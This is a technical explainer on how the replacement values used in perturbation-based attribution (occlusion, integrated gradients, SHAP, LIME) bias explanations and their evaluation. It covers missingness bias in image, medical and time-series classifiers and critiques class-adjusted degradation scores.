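A very narrow cue is also easy to miss because software replaces the integral with a sum over points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough, and they advise developers to check that the scores add up to the difference in output. If the cue fades before the first point, the scores for A add up to about 0.45 instead of 0.91, and the check would reveal the error.

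Their other check, that the baseline's output is close to zero, can miss the cue. With $b = -1$, the baseline has a probability of 0.047 for class 1, so it passes this check for A. But that probability is low because the model treats zeros as a sign of class 0, and features 2 and 3 receive a third of A's total.

An alternative is a baseline that is neutral between the classes. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) argues that the baseline should lie on the classifier's decision boundary, and *FRInGe* (2026) defines the reference point by the model's predicted probabilities instead of by pixel values. A neutral baseline makes the totals equal. With a baseline probability of 0.5, the scores add up to 0.45 for both A and B.

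However, it doesn't remove the cue from the individual scores. With $b = -1$, the input (⅔, 0, 0) has $z = 2 - 2 = 0$, so it is neutral. With this input as the baseline, the Shapley values in log-odds are 1, 1 and 1 for A, and 5, −1 and −1 for B. Both sets add up to 3, but features 2 and 3 still get positive scores in one class and negative scores in the other. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* notes that even a single-layer network has infinitely many neutral inputs if it has more than one continuous feature. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) accordingly says that, for medical data, the baseline should not only have a neutral output but also be a plausible input that resembles the one being explained.

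### Features that already equal the replacement value

In a third input, C = (1, 0, 1), the second feature is zero before anyone alters it. With $b = -1$, this zero lowers $z$ from 3 to 2, so the cue affects the original prediction.

Occlusion with zeros gives C the scores 4, 0 and 1. Feature 2 scores 0 because replacing a zero with a zero changes nothing. Shapley values with a zero baseline give it 0 for the same reason, and integrated gradients gives it 0 because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero. Sarpong and Commey list this as a formal requirement called missingness, under which a feature equal to its reference value must score zero.

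These scores are backward. Feature 2 scores 0, even though the cue affected the prediction for C through that feature. Feature 3 had no influence on the prediction but scores 1 because the method inserted a zero there. Replacing features with 1 instead of 0 would give feature 2 a score of −1, correctly showing that its zero counts against class 1.

In the pneumonia data, a method that replaces values with zero would likewise give heart rate no credit for lowering the predicted risk of a patient whose heart rate was missing.

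### How the replacement value matters without a class cue

Scores and rankings can depend on the replacement value even if the model has no special response to it. Picard and colleagues demonstrate this with a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + c$. They use the deletion score, which is the sum of the model's outputs after each step in MoRF order. Lower scores are better.

In a linear model, setting feature $i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so the output falls fastest if the features with the largest $w_i x_i$ are removed first. Occlusion and integrated gradients from a zero baseline produce exactly this order, as do gradient times input and RISE, which averages the output over many random masks. All four methods therefore get the best possible deletion score.

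The second case adds random noise, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, to the existing value. On average this changes the output by $w_i/2$, whatever the value of $x_i$, so the best order depends only on the weights. Picard and colleagues conclude that the best methods in this case are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

The direction of their result appears to be reversed. The noise is always positive, so adding it to a feature with a large positive weight raises the output. To keep the deletion score low, the features with the smallest weights would have to come first, but the gradient ranks the largest first. The main point still holds, because the best order under noise does not depend on the input.

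For example, let $f = 3x_1 + x_2$. Replacement with zero ranks the features by weight times value. Feature 2 comes first at the input (1, 5), where the products are 3 and 5, and feature 1 comes first at (5, 1), where they are 15 and 1. With added noise, the best order is the same at both inputs.

If a feature has a weight of zero in a linear model, no replacement value can give it any credit. The choice of replacement value only redistributes credit among features that the model uses. A class cue, however, can give credit to features that have no influence on the prediction, as it did in the three-feature example.

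In deep networks, the two effects are hard to separate. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the ranking by deletion score changed considerably with the replacement value. Rankings by DS, the gap between the two orders, were also unstable. Class cues may cause some of this instability, but some would remain without them.

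### Is such a score wrong?

With $b = -1$, feature 2 of input A gets an occlusion score of 1. Researchers disagree about whether such a score is a mistake.

One can argue that the nonzero score for feature 2 is correct, because setting the feature to zero does lower the log-odds by 1, and a score of 0 would misdescribe the model. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that asking how far a feature is responsible for an output makes sense only once we specify what the input should be instead. They treat the numbers fed into the algorithm as causes of its output and keep them separate from the real properties of the patient or object. On this view, replacing a feature's value is an experiment on the model, and the score measures the effect on its output.

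Choosing a reference is then part of choosing what to explain. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, imagine a moving company whose model recommends every man and no women. For a male applicant, being male gets a score of 0.10 against the actual pool of applicants, 90% of whom are men, and 0.50 against a pool with equal numbers of men and women. Both scores are accurate, because his recommendation of 1 is compared with an average of 0.9 in the first pool and 0.5 in the second. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) similarly explains the prediction for an older man once against the general population and once against other older men.

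This also fits how people explain things. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws on social science research finding that people usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. A score isn't defective just because it depends on a comparison, and it can be useful. If blackening healthy tissue changes a diagnosis, the hospital should know, and a method that removed the effect from the scores would hide it.

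The opposing argument is about how readers interpret the score. A heat map colors the patient's tissue, and few readers will think of the score as a comparison between that tissue and the black square that replaced it. Even Sundararajan and colleagues write that when the baseline's output is near zero, the scores can be interpreted as dividing up the output itself, which leaves out the comparison. This interpretation seems safe for input A, because its baseline meets that condition, but it assigns a third of the total to two features that played no part in the prediction.

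Hase, Xie and Bansal make this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They concede that, for a given trained model, replacing the features undoubtedly caused the change in output. But they argue that people expect a score to reflect how the model learned to interpret the features as evidence. They call a score "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, if it conveys a different kind of information than people expect.

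One example is a language model trained to classify single words by sentiment. To explain the model's output for a word, a method replaces the word with a special mask symbol and compares the two outputs. The symbol never occurred in the training data, so the model's response to it, which is part of every score, depends largely on the model's starting weights and other settings.

This argument is strongest when the model's response to a replacement value is an accident of extrapolation. It is weaker when the model learned the response from its training data, as the pneumonia model did for a heart rate of zero. But even then, a doctor would misread the score of 0.26 for the patient with a heart rate of 80 as being about that heart rate.

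In a related dispute, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right definition of SHAP scores depends on the purpose. They compared two versions. The first changes features independently, so a feature that the model doesn't use gets no credit. The second uses the conditional expectation, which can give credit to an unused feature if it is correlated with a used one. In a simple example from Janzing and colleagues, the model is $f = x_1$ and the two features are always equal, each 0 or 1 with the same probability. At (1, 1), the second version gives both features a score of ¼.

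The first version was more useful for loan applicants who wanted to lower their predicted risk of default. When Chen, Janizek and colleagues set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their averages, the predicted risk fell much further with the first version's rankings than with the second's. This result is close to guaranteed, because in their linear model the first version's score for a feature is the change in log-odds from setting that feature to its average. The second version was better at finding the 40 genes, out of 1,000 candidates, that determined a simulated drug response.

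Many replacement values serve little purpose as points of comparison. An applicant compared with the average can at least try to get closer to it, but no patient or doctor wants to know why a scan looks more like a tumor than the same scan with a black square in it. Merrick and Taly also want references to be relevant to the question, so their defense covers only comparisons that someone has a reason to make, which may exclude comparisons with a default of zero.

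Some common interpretations of the scores would be unreliable even if the class cue were removed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for a broad family of methods including integrated gradients and SHAP, a positive score doesn't necessarily mean that increasing the feature would increase the output. A score of zero also doesn't mean that the output is insensitive to the feature, as input C illustrates.

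It is less clear how much misleading scores harm users. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 participants to predict a simulated AI's decisions about time series from highlighted regions. Participants did worse when the highlights overlapped the true region by only 70% or 55% than when they matched it fully. The comparison between 85% and 100% overlap was inconclusive. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to the accuracy of their predictions only when the highlights were fully correct, so users may not notice that an explanation has misled them. The researchers set these errors by hand, and nobody has shown that errors from a class cue have the same effect.

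Appealing to the chosen comparison is a much weaker defense of perturbation tests than of attribution scores. An attribution score of 1 for feature 2 is at least correct for a comparison with zeros. But researchers use DS to judge explanations, and A and B came with the same correct ranking for the same model. If 0.61 and 0.18 accurately measure how the model responds to zeros, they can't also measure the quality of the two explanations.

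## What classifiers predict when parts of an input are blanked out

The class cue in the three-feature model came from its formula. To find out how trained networks respond to blanks, Jain and colleagues blanked out parts of photographs and recorded which classes two networks predicted. Their 2022 study introduced the term "missingness bias", and later studies reuse several of its measurements.

### Black patches on photographs

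The study used 10,000 ImageNet photographs and two main networks of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole image. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a set. Each photograph had 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The researchers removed patches in random order, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient, using a ResNet-50's saliency map to rank them. They removed the same patches in the same order for both networks. For the ResNet, they removed a patch by painting it black.

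With half of the patches black, the ResNet assigned many of the photographs to a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Class entropy measures this concentration:

$$H = -\sum_c q_c \ln q_c,$$

where $q_c$ is the share of photographs that the network assigns to class $c$. It is 6.9 if a thousand classes are equally frequent and 0 if every photograph gets the same label. Jain and colleagues found that it fell severely as more patches turned black.

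Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) ran a similar experiment in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Averaged over all amounts of masking, the class entropy of a ResNet-50 was 2.6 with randomly placed black patches, about what 13 equally frequent classes would produce, and 3.3 with gray patches. It was 5.7 with their own method, which keeps the network from processing the masked area. The same content was missing in all three cases, so most of the drop in entropy came from the patches that replaced it.

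The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were blacked out first. These patches mostly show background, so removing them should have little effect, and Jain and colleagues conclude that the black patches themselves caused most of the changes. They acknowledge that saliency is only a rough guide to relevance, but the entropy figures support the same conclusion.

A changed label could still be a reasonable guess from what remains visible. The researchers checked this by measuring how closely each new label was related to the original in WordNet, a database that organizes words by meaning. By the time a quarter of the photograph was black, the ResNet's new labels were largely unrelated to the old ones. In one example, the label changed from flatworm to crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing.

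Three other convolutional designs gave similar results, as did a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial inputs. In a more practical test, the researchers blacked out the people in 21,634 photographs and checked whether each network still predicted the same other objects. The ResNet's list changed more than the transformer's. Someone using this procedure to find out whether a network relies on people to recognize, say, a surfboard could easily get the wrong answer.

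### Removing patches without painting over them

A vision transformer can process an image with patches removed, so the patches don't need replacement values. It first turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that describes the patch's content and position. Layers of self-attention then combine information from all the tokens, and these layers can handle any number of them. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of the unwanted patches before the first of these layers. The remaining tokens still encoded the correct position of each visible patch.

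When tokens were dropped, the transformer's predictions stayed spread across the classes. It often kept its original label even when large parts of the photograph were missing, and when the label changed, the new one was usually related. For example, it labeled the flatworm as either a flatworm or a sea slug.

This comparison changes both the network and the way of removing patches. An appendix separates the two by blacking out patches for the transformer too. With blacked-out patches, the transformer showed much less bias than the ResNet, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. So part of the advantage comes from the network or from its training, since the researchers trained the two types of network with different settings.

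Retraining on photographs with half of the patches missing made the ResNet much more stable but barely changed the behavior of the transformer with dropped tokens. Jain and colleagues therefore see no need to retrain transformers. They prefer to avoid retraining because it produces a different network, and an explanation of that network's predictions may not hold for the original.

### What happened to the explanations

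LIME scores patches by blanking out random combinations of them, so a network's response to blanks affects the scores. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight replacement colors, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or to full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colors, they compared the two lists of top-ranked patches using Jaccard similarity, the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches, for a similarity of about 0.05.

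For the ResNet, explanations made with different colors agreed little more than random ones did. Someone who wanted to know which patches the network had used would get eight largely unrelated answers for the same photograph. Some of the disagreement may be sampling error, because LIME had to estimate 196 coefficients from 1,000 altered images. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because dropping a token involves no color, so their agreement doesn't show that they were correct.

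The researchers then graded explanations with the top-k ablation test, a perturbation test that removes the $k$ highest-ranked patches and records how many photographs keep their original label. The fewer there are, the better the explanation is supposed to be. They tested four rankings on the ResNet:

- LIME scores for that network
- LIME scores for an identical network trained with a different random seed
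- LIME scores for the transformer
- a random ranking

All four rankings changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, its own LIME scores changed the most predictions, followed by those of its twin with a different seed. The ResNet's scores and the random ranking changed few.

The test wasn't working, so its result isn't good evidence that LIME's explanations of the ResNet were worthless. A random ranking contains no information about the network, so its result shows what happens when any $k$ patches turn black. If 20 random black patches change 90% of the labels, even a perfect ranking can do at most 10 percentage points better, and a good explanation would get nearly the same score as a useless one.

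We therefore can't judge how good LIME's scores were from the equal grades. The evidence against the scores comes from the experiment with eight colors, which didn't use the test. LIME had an advantage in the test, because LIME and the test both blank out patches, but it still did no better than chance. Without the random ranking, a researcher would have seen three explanations with equal grades and might have concluded that they were equally good.

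On the ResNet, a method that searches for the smallest mask that lowers the network's confidence also produced explanations indistinguishable from random ones.

After the ResNet was retrained on masked photographs, its own explanation scored best and the test distinguished the four rankings. However, retraining changed both the LIME scores and the ResNet's response to the test, so this result doesn't show how much of the original tie was due to poor explanations and how much to the test.

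### Brain scans, exam questions and patient records

A March 2026 paper by Sridhar and colleagues is the source of the brain scan whose label changed from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumor remained visible. The classifier was a vision transformer given the scan with patches blacked out, so transformers can have the bias too. It still predicted "tumor" when given only a subset of the relevant features.

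A single scan could be unrepresentative, so the researchers also looked at how predictions shifted across scans. As they blacked out more patches, the predictions moved toward "healthy", even when they spared the central patches, where a tumor is most likely to be. Hiding the tumor therefore can't explain the whole shift, although some tumors may lie outside the center.

They found the bias in all three types of data they tested:

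| Data | Model | What replaces a removed feature |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, chest X-rays, breast tissue images | ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Black patches |
| Two sets of medical exam questions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model | The string "UNKWORDS" in place of each word |
| Patient records, breast tumor measurements, fetal heart recordings | XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees | The mean of the feature |

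Their measure compares how often the model predicts each class before and after removal, and it is zero if the frequencies don't change. It was 0.17 for the chest X-rays and 0.10 for the breast tumor measurements. For comparison, a model that originally predicted two classes equally often would score 0.10 if the split moved to about 72% and 28%, and 0.17 if it moved to about 78% and 22%.

Token dropping also looks less reliable in their results than it did on ImageNet. When they modified the transformer to ignore the removed patches, as Jain and colleagues had done, the measure for chest X-rays fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. XGBoost can accept missing values directly, but doing this with the breast tumor data raised the measure from 0.10 to 0.21. A model's built-in handling of missing features can evidently favor a class too.

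### Newer measurements on vision and language models

Blanks can also distort a model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with a probability of 0.8 are correct. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measured the calibration error of four ImageNet classifiers after replacing parts of the photographs with zeros. The highest error at any amount of masking was 0.42 for a ResNet-50 and 0.38 for DenseNet-121, which are both convolutional networks. It was 0.26 for a vision transformer and 0.20 for SigLIP, which classifies images by matching them to text labels. Blurring those parts instead reduced the highest error to below 0.08 for every model except the ResNet-50, which stayed at 0.42.

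Poor calibration isn't the same as a shift toward a class, since a model can be overconfident about every class equally. But the paper connects the two with a formula. Let $v(S)$ be the importance of a set of features $S$, defined as how much lower the model's average loss is when $S$ is visible than when every feature has its replacement value. With the cross-entropy loss,

$$v(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset) + I(f_S, Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S).$$

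The first term measures how far $f_\emptyset$, the output when every part of the input is replaced, is from the true class frequencies $P_Y$. The second is the information that $f_S$, the output with $S$ visible, provides about the true class $Y$. The third is the calibration error of $f_S$.

Suppose half of all patients have a tumor, and the network gives every fully blanked scan a probability of 0.95 for "healthy". The first term is then about 0.83, while features can contribute at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ through the second term, because that is the total information in a choice between two equally likely classes. If a few visible patches restore good calibration, most of their measured importance comes from correcting the network's response to blanks.

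Some recent vision transformers stay accurate when many patches are missing. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) ranks patches by a score computed from the network's internal features. Masking the high-scoring patches, which are mostly background, did not reduce accuracy even when more than half of the image was masked, and one transformer's accuracy rose by 1.2%. Masking 70% of the image starting with the low-scoring patches, which contain more of the object, cut accuracy by up to 60%. In these networks, losing the object reduced accuracy far more than the blanks themselves did.

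Robustness also depends on training. *Growing to See* (2026) compares two differently pretrained versions of DINOv3 ViT-L, a large transformer. On intact images their accuracy differed by only 0.84 percentage points. With half of each image masked at random, one kept about 75% of its original accuracy and the other about 52%. Accuracy on intact images is therefore a poor guide to how a network will respond to blanks. These figures don't break down the errors by class, so they can't be used to determine whether the predictions favored any class.

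Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could in principle reply that they can't see anything. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered 73% of questions when the image was entirely black. It answered 73% to 75% when the image was white, gray or noise, and 71% when it was an unrelated photograph.

Black and noise are both common replacement values, but some other models respond to them very differently. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), five models could choose "unknown" as an answer. Gemma-12B chose it for 9% of the questions when 75% of the image was black, and for 78% when the same share was noise. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 5% and 81%. The other three models almost never chose it, and none of the five chose it when they received no image.

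Deleting a word from a text avoids the need for a replacement value, but it can leave an ungrammatical sentence. *ICE* (2026) tests how robust attribution scores for language models are to different ways of removing words. Switching between deleting words and replacing them with other text changed faithfulness scores by up to 44 percentage points. In 18 of 56 English test settings that used deletion, the explanations did worse than random ones. However, replacement words may retain some of the information that the test was supposed to remove.

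### Why a shift toward a class doesn't reveal its cause

A rise in "crossword puzzle" or "healthy" predictions shows that blanking skews the output, but not why. The network may have learned to associate the replacement value with the class, recognized a pattern in the blanks, or fallen back on a default answer. The bias measures in these studies can't distinguish these causes because they count predicted labels, and each cause can change the counts in the same way.

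Balasubramanian and Feizi came closest to separating the effects of lost content, mask color and mask shape, and some of their results point to shape. Averaged over all amounts of masking, the ResNet-50's accuracy was 18% when square patches were blacked out in random order and 34% when the most salient squares went first. If lost content were the main problem, removing the most salient squares first should have done more harm. They attribute the reversal to the crossword-like pattern that scattered squares make, since the most salient squares tend to form one connected area. The reversal disappeared when they masked irregular segments that follow the contours of the image. Accuracy was then 35% or 40% with random removal, depending on how they divided the image, and 20% or 12% when the most salient segments went first.

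For other photographs, the mask's color affected the prediction. With the bird blacked out in photographs of prairie grouse, the network often predicted "black grouse". A crossword-like pattern can't explain this error, since the mask was a single bird-shaped region.

The outline of a mask can also reveal the object's class. A black area shaped like sunglasses may lead the network to predict sunglasses, even when no pixel of the object remains. To test this, the researchers cut each mask into four pieces and moved the pieces to opposite corners, which destroyed the outline but kept the amount of black the same. For objects with distinctive shapes, such as sunglasses and obelisks, black and gray masks with the original outline reduced accuracy much less than the researchers' own masking method did. In such cases the mask supports the correct class, so a perturbation test would underestimate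 the importance of the masked object.

The same network thus responded to pattern, color and outline in different photographs. A single number for the overall shift combines these effects, some of which may cancel each other out.

With vision-language models, the question itself can cause the skew. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) tested 62 models on whether a quantity stays the same when something changes its appearance. Given an empty image, the models tended to answer that the quantity was unchanged, and those with the strongest tendency did better on the real task. The researchers found a similar, slightly weaker relationship when they provided no image, and concluded that the tendency comes mainly from the text. A model that answers "unchanged" for a blank image may therefore be responding only to the question.

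A matched comparison can rule out some of the possible causes. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes one using 452 chest X-rays on which radiologists had marked the relevant area. The researchers blacked out the marked area in one version of each X-ray and a rectangle of the same size and shape on the opposite side of the chest in another. If a model's answers change more often in the first version, the rectangle's color, size and shape alone can't explain the difference. Its position still could, because a black rectangle over one lung may look more like disease than the same rectangle over the other.

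Sridhar and colleagues had no such comparison for the brain scans. They call missingness bias a "superficial artifact" because a simple adjustment of the model's outputs removed most of it. But such an adjustment can work whatever caused the bias. In the three-feature model, adding 1 to the log-odds of class 1 for every inserted zero would cancel the cue exactly, even if the model had learned it from the training data.

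## Time series: a test that responds to one class and not the other

In February 2025, Baer and colleagues examined whether perturbation tests work equally well for every class of sensor recording. They did so because, in earlier experiments, many recordings had kept their predicted label even after researchers replaced the points that supposedly mattered most.

The main example came from *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023). Schlegel and Keim trained small convolutional networks on three sets of recordings. They ranked the time points with seven attribution methods, replaced more and more of the top-ranked points in 16 ways, and counted the recordings whose label changed. According to Baer and colleagues, on most of the data sets, no replacement changed the labels of more than about 60% of the recordings.

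Schlegel and Keim's own figures support this for only one data set. On FordA, a set of engine noise recordings, their best combination of method and replacement changed 2,088 of 3,601 labels, or 58%. The best combination changed 95% of labels on FordB, which is also engine noise, and almost all labels on ElectricDevices, which records household electricity use.

The FordA figure still hints at a one-sided response. FordA has two classes of almost equal size, so a replacement that could change the labels of only one class would change about half of all labels. Baer and colleagues suspected that class cues could cause such a response, and they looked for it.

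### Four data sets, two networks and five methods

They used four data sets from a public archive of time series:

| Data set | What it records | Classes | Points per series | Test accuracy (ResNet / InceptionTime) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | Engine noise | 2 | 500 | 94% / 95% |
| FordB | Engine noise, with noisier test recordings | 2 | 500 | 80% / 85% |
| Wafer | Sensor readings from silicon wafer production | 2 | 152 | 99% / 99.8% |
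| ElectricDevices | A household device's electricity use over a day | 7 | 96 | 72% / 70% |

ResNet and InceptionTime are both convolutional networks. InceptionTime runs filters of several lengths side by side, so it can pick up both short and long patterns. The five attribution methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, occlusion and Gradient SHAP, which approximates SHAP by averaging gradients at points between the input and randomly chosen baselines.

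Baer and colleagues replaced time points in six ways:

- with zero
- with the average of the stretch leading up to the point, which covers 10% of the series
- with the same value but the opposite sign
- with the highest value in the series minus the point's own value
- with normally distributed noise that has the series' mean and standard deviation
- with uniform noise between the series' lowest and highest values

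They also tried nine constants from −2 to 2, in steps of 0.5. The archive's recordings are standardized, so a constant of 2 is two standard deviations above the mean.

For each data set, they drew 300 test series per class and explained the class the network predicted. They then replaced 2% of the points at a time and stopped at 50%. The MoRF and LeRF orders therefore replace different halves of the series, so the two curves don't have to meet at the end.

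Occlusion, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP usually had the best mean degradation scores, while plain gradients scored around or below zero. Replacing values with zero or the local average usually gave the highest scores. But a method's score could change from positive to negative depending on the replacement. On Wafer with InceptionTime, occlusion scored 0.28 with zeros, 0.06 with the local average and −0.20 with normally distributed noise. These scores would usually be interpreted as showing that the explanations are moderately good, nearly uninformative and wrong, respectively, even though the explanations and the network were the same in each case.

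### Scores near zero for class 0

Baer and colleagues examined FordB in the most detail, using InceptionTime and the local average. For occlusion, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP, class 1 scores spread widely, with a long tail of high values, while class 0 scores clustered tightly around zero. For plain gradients and SmoothGrad, class 1 scores were mostly negative and class 0 scores again centered near zero.

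They then used only occlusion and compared the six replacements. Class 0 stayed near zero under all of them. Class 1 varied widely and responded most to normally distributed noise, followed by zero and the local average.

Class 0 scored near zero whether a method did well or badly on class 1. Poor explanations are an unlikely cause, because all five methods would have to fail on the same class. A shared cause in the network or the test is more plausible.

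A score of zero can mean that the probability stayed high in both orders or that it fell equally in both. Baer and colleagues take this score to mean that replacement had little effect on class 0. Their interpretation fits the results for replacement with zeros, because replacing the top-ranked points of class 1 recordings with zeros moved them toward class 0, and the same replacement would hardly move class 0 recordings away from class 0. The interpretation is less certain for uniform noise, which produced scores close to zero in both classes.

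### The class-adjusted degradation score

To measure such differences across all their experiments, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the mean score. For two classes, the class-adjusted degradation score is

$$\mathrm{DS}_c(\alpha) = \overline{\mathrm{DS}} - \alpha\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1 - \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0\bigr|,$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{DS}}$ is the mean over all series, $\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1$ and $\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0$ are the means of the two classes, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, from 0 to 1. The study uses $\alpha = 1$.

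With equally many series in each class, the overall mean lies halfway between the two class means, and the penalty is half the distance between them. Subtracting it leads to the lower one:

$$\mathrm{DS}_c(1) = \frac{\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1 + \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0}{2} - \frac{\bigl|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1 - \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0\bigr|}{2} = \min\bigl(\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1, \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0\bigr).$$

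Baer and colleagues drew 300 series from each class, so we can recover both class means from the two averages they published. The higher class mean is then twice the overall mean, minus the adjusted score.

On FordA with InceptionTime and zero replacement, occlusion has a mean score of 0.205 and an adjusted score of −0.001. One class therefore averages about 0.00 and the other about 0.41, so 0.205 describes neither. The same calculation for all five methods gives:

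| Method | Mean DS | Class-adjusted DS | Class nearer zero | Other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.205 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.173 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.346 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.149 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.298 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| Plain gradients | −0.096 | −0.197 | 0.005 | −0.197 |

The ranking of the methods by mean score comes entirely from one class. In the other class, all five are within 0.005 of zero.

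This also explains another of the study's main findings, that the replacements with the highest mean scores often show the largest class differences. If one class stays at zero and the other averages $a$, the mean score and the penalty both equal $a/2$, so they rise together. The finding therefore adds little to the fact that one class doesn't respond.

Baer and colleagues consider the adjusted score particularly useful for unbalanced data, but with classes of unequal size it no longer equals the lower class mean. Suppose 90% of the series belong to a class that averages 0 and 10% to a class that averages 0.4. The overall mean is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.2, so the adjusted score is −0.16, lower than either class mean. It can also drop below −1, outside the range of the original score. Averaging the class means instead of all the series would avoid both problems.

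### What happened with other constants

If a network associates zero with one class, a different constant might favor the other class or neither. For occlusion on InceptionTime, the adjusted scores, and so the lower of the two class means, were:

| Data set | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | −0.083 | −0.091 | −0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| FordB | −0.056 | −0.076 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.028 | 0.005 |
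| Wafer | −0.374 | −0.337 | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.030 |

Baer and colleagues note that 0.5 often worked best on the two Ford data sets, but even the best score in the table is below 0.06. None of these constants let occlusion score well in both classes on these data sets.

Large negative constants pushed one class's score below zero, but large positive ones didn't. Baer and colleagues conclude that the test's result depends on how well the replacement value matches what the network has learned about each class.

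The adjusted score is poorly suited to testing whether individual values act as class cues. If they do, the class that responds should change at some point in the sweep. A constant associated with class 0 would leave class 0 unresponsive and class 1 responsive, and a constant associated with class 1 would do the opposite. But the adjusted score uses the lower of the two class means without identifying which class it belongs to, so the score could stay the same when the classes switch.

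### A class defined by the absence of a pattern

Baer and colleagues infer a learned bias from the pattern of the scores. They don't report what the networks predict for a constant series, which would be more direct evidence. Much of the pattern also fits a different explanation that involves no association between values and classes.

Imagine a network that detects engine faults by listening for a rattle, which takes up a fifth of a recording. Let the log-odds of a fault be

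$$z = -3 + 6s,$$

where $s$ is the share of the rattle that is still present. A faulty engine has $s = 1$ and a healthy one has $s = 0$, so the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.953 in both cases. The −3 doesn't depend on how common faults are. Without a negative constant, the network couldn't label healthy engines correctly.

The test runs in steps of 2%, up to 50%, with an explanation that correctly ranks the rattle first. For a faulty engine, the MoRF order removes the rattle in the first ten steps and the LeRF order never removes it, which gives a degradation score of 0.74. A healthy engine has no rattle to remove, so both curves stay at 0.953 and the score is exactly 0, whatever the ranking. The mean across the two classes is 0.37, and the adjusted score is 0.

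The formula has no term for zeros or any other replacement value. The classes get different scores because replacing values can destroy the pattern that identifies a faulty engine but can't create that pattern in a healthy engine's recording.

The Ford classes have this structure. In *Transformation Based Ensembles for Time Series Classification*, Bagnall, Davis and colleagues describe the task as diagnosing from engine noise whether part of the vehicle has a certain symptom, and they call the recordings positive or negative. Baer and colleagues numbered the classes in the order of the original labels. If the positive recordings are the ones with the symptom and have the higher label, as is usual, then the unresponsive class 0 is the one without the symptom.

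The methods people have used to solve the task also make an association with zero less likely. In a 2008 competition, the best entry for FordB classified the recordings by their autocorrelation, which measures how strongly values a fixed time apart vary together. The runner-up used the power spectrum, which shows how strong each frequency is. The classes therefore seem to differ more in the rhythm of the noise than in its level. A flat stretch removes that rhythm, but a single value near zero is ordinary in standardized engine noise, unlike the heart rate of zero in the pneumonia data, which stood for a group of healthier patients.

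The results for the six replacements support the same conclusion. On FordB, class 0 stayed near zero with constant values, local averages, two kinds of noise and values of the opposite sign. For learned associations to explain this, all six replacements would have to favor class 0, or at least not disturb it. A network that detects a symptom would give this result as long as none of the replacements imitated the symptom.

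The negative constants are harder to explain this way, because in the rattle example no constant can produce a negative score for a correct explanation. The negative scores may come from a mismatch between the explanation and the test. Occlusion and integrated gradients usually compare the input with zero, so they tend to rank points far from zero highly. If the test replaces points with −1, a high-ranked point that is already near −1 hardly changes, while a low-ranked point near zero moves by a full standard deviation.

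But the same reasoning applies to +1, which did not produce negative scores in the table. Unless the recordings are lopsided around their mean, this difference suggests that the networks do respond to whether a replacement is high or low. Both explanations could be partly right. A missing symptom could explain the scores near zero, and a response to low values could explain the negative ones.

### Evidence from Schlegel and Keim's network

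Schlegel and Keim reached a conclusion similar to the absent-pattern explanation for their own FordB network. They think the network learned a fixed version of one class and assigns everything else to the other, which makes it more like an outlier detector than a proper classifier.

Their counts are hard to reconcile with this, because a class that consists of "everything else" should keep its label when information disappears. In the best case, only 164 of the 3,636 predictions stayed the same. The two classes are nearly equal in size, so even if all 164 were in one class, about 90% of that class's predictions must have changed.

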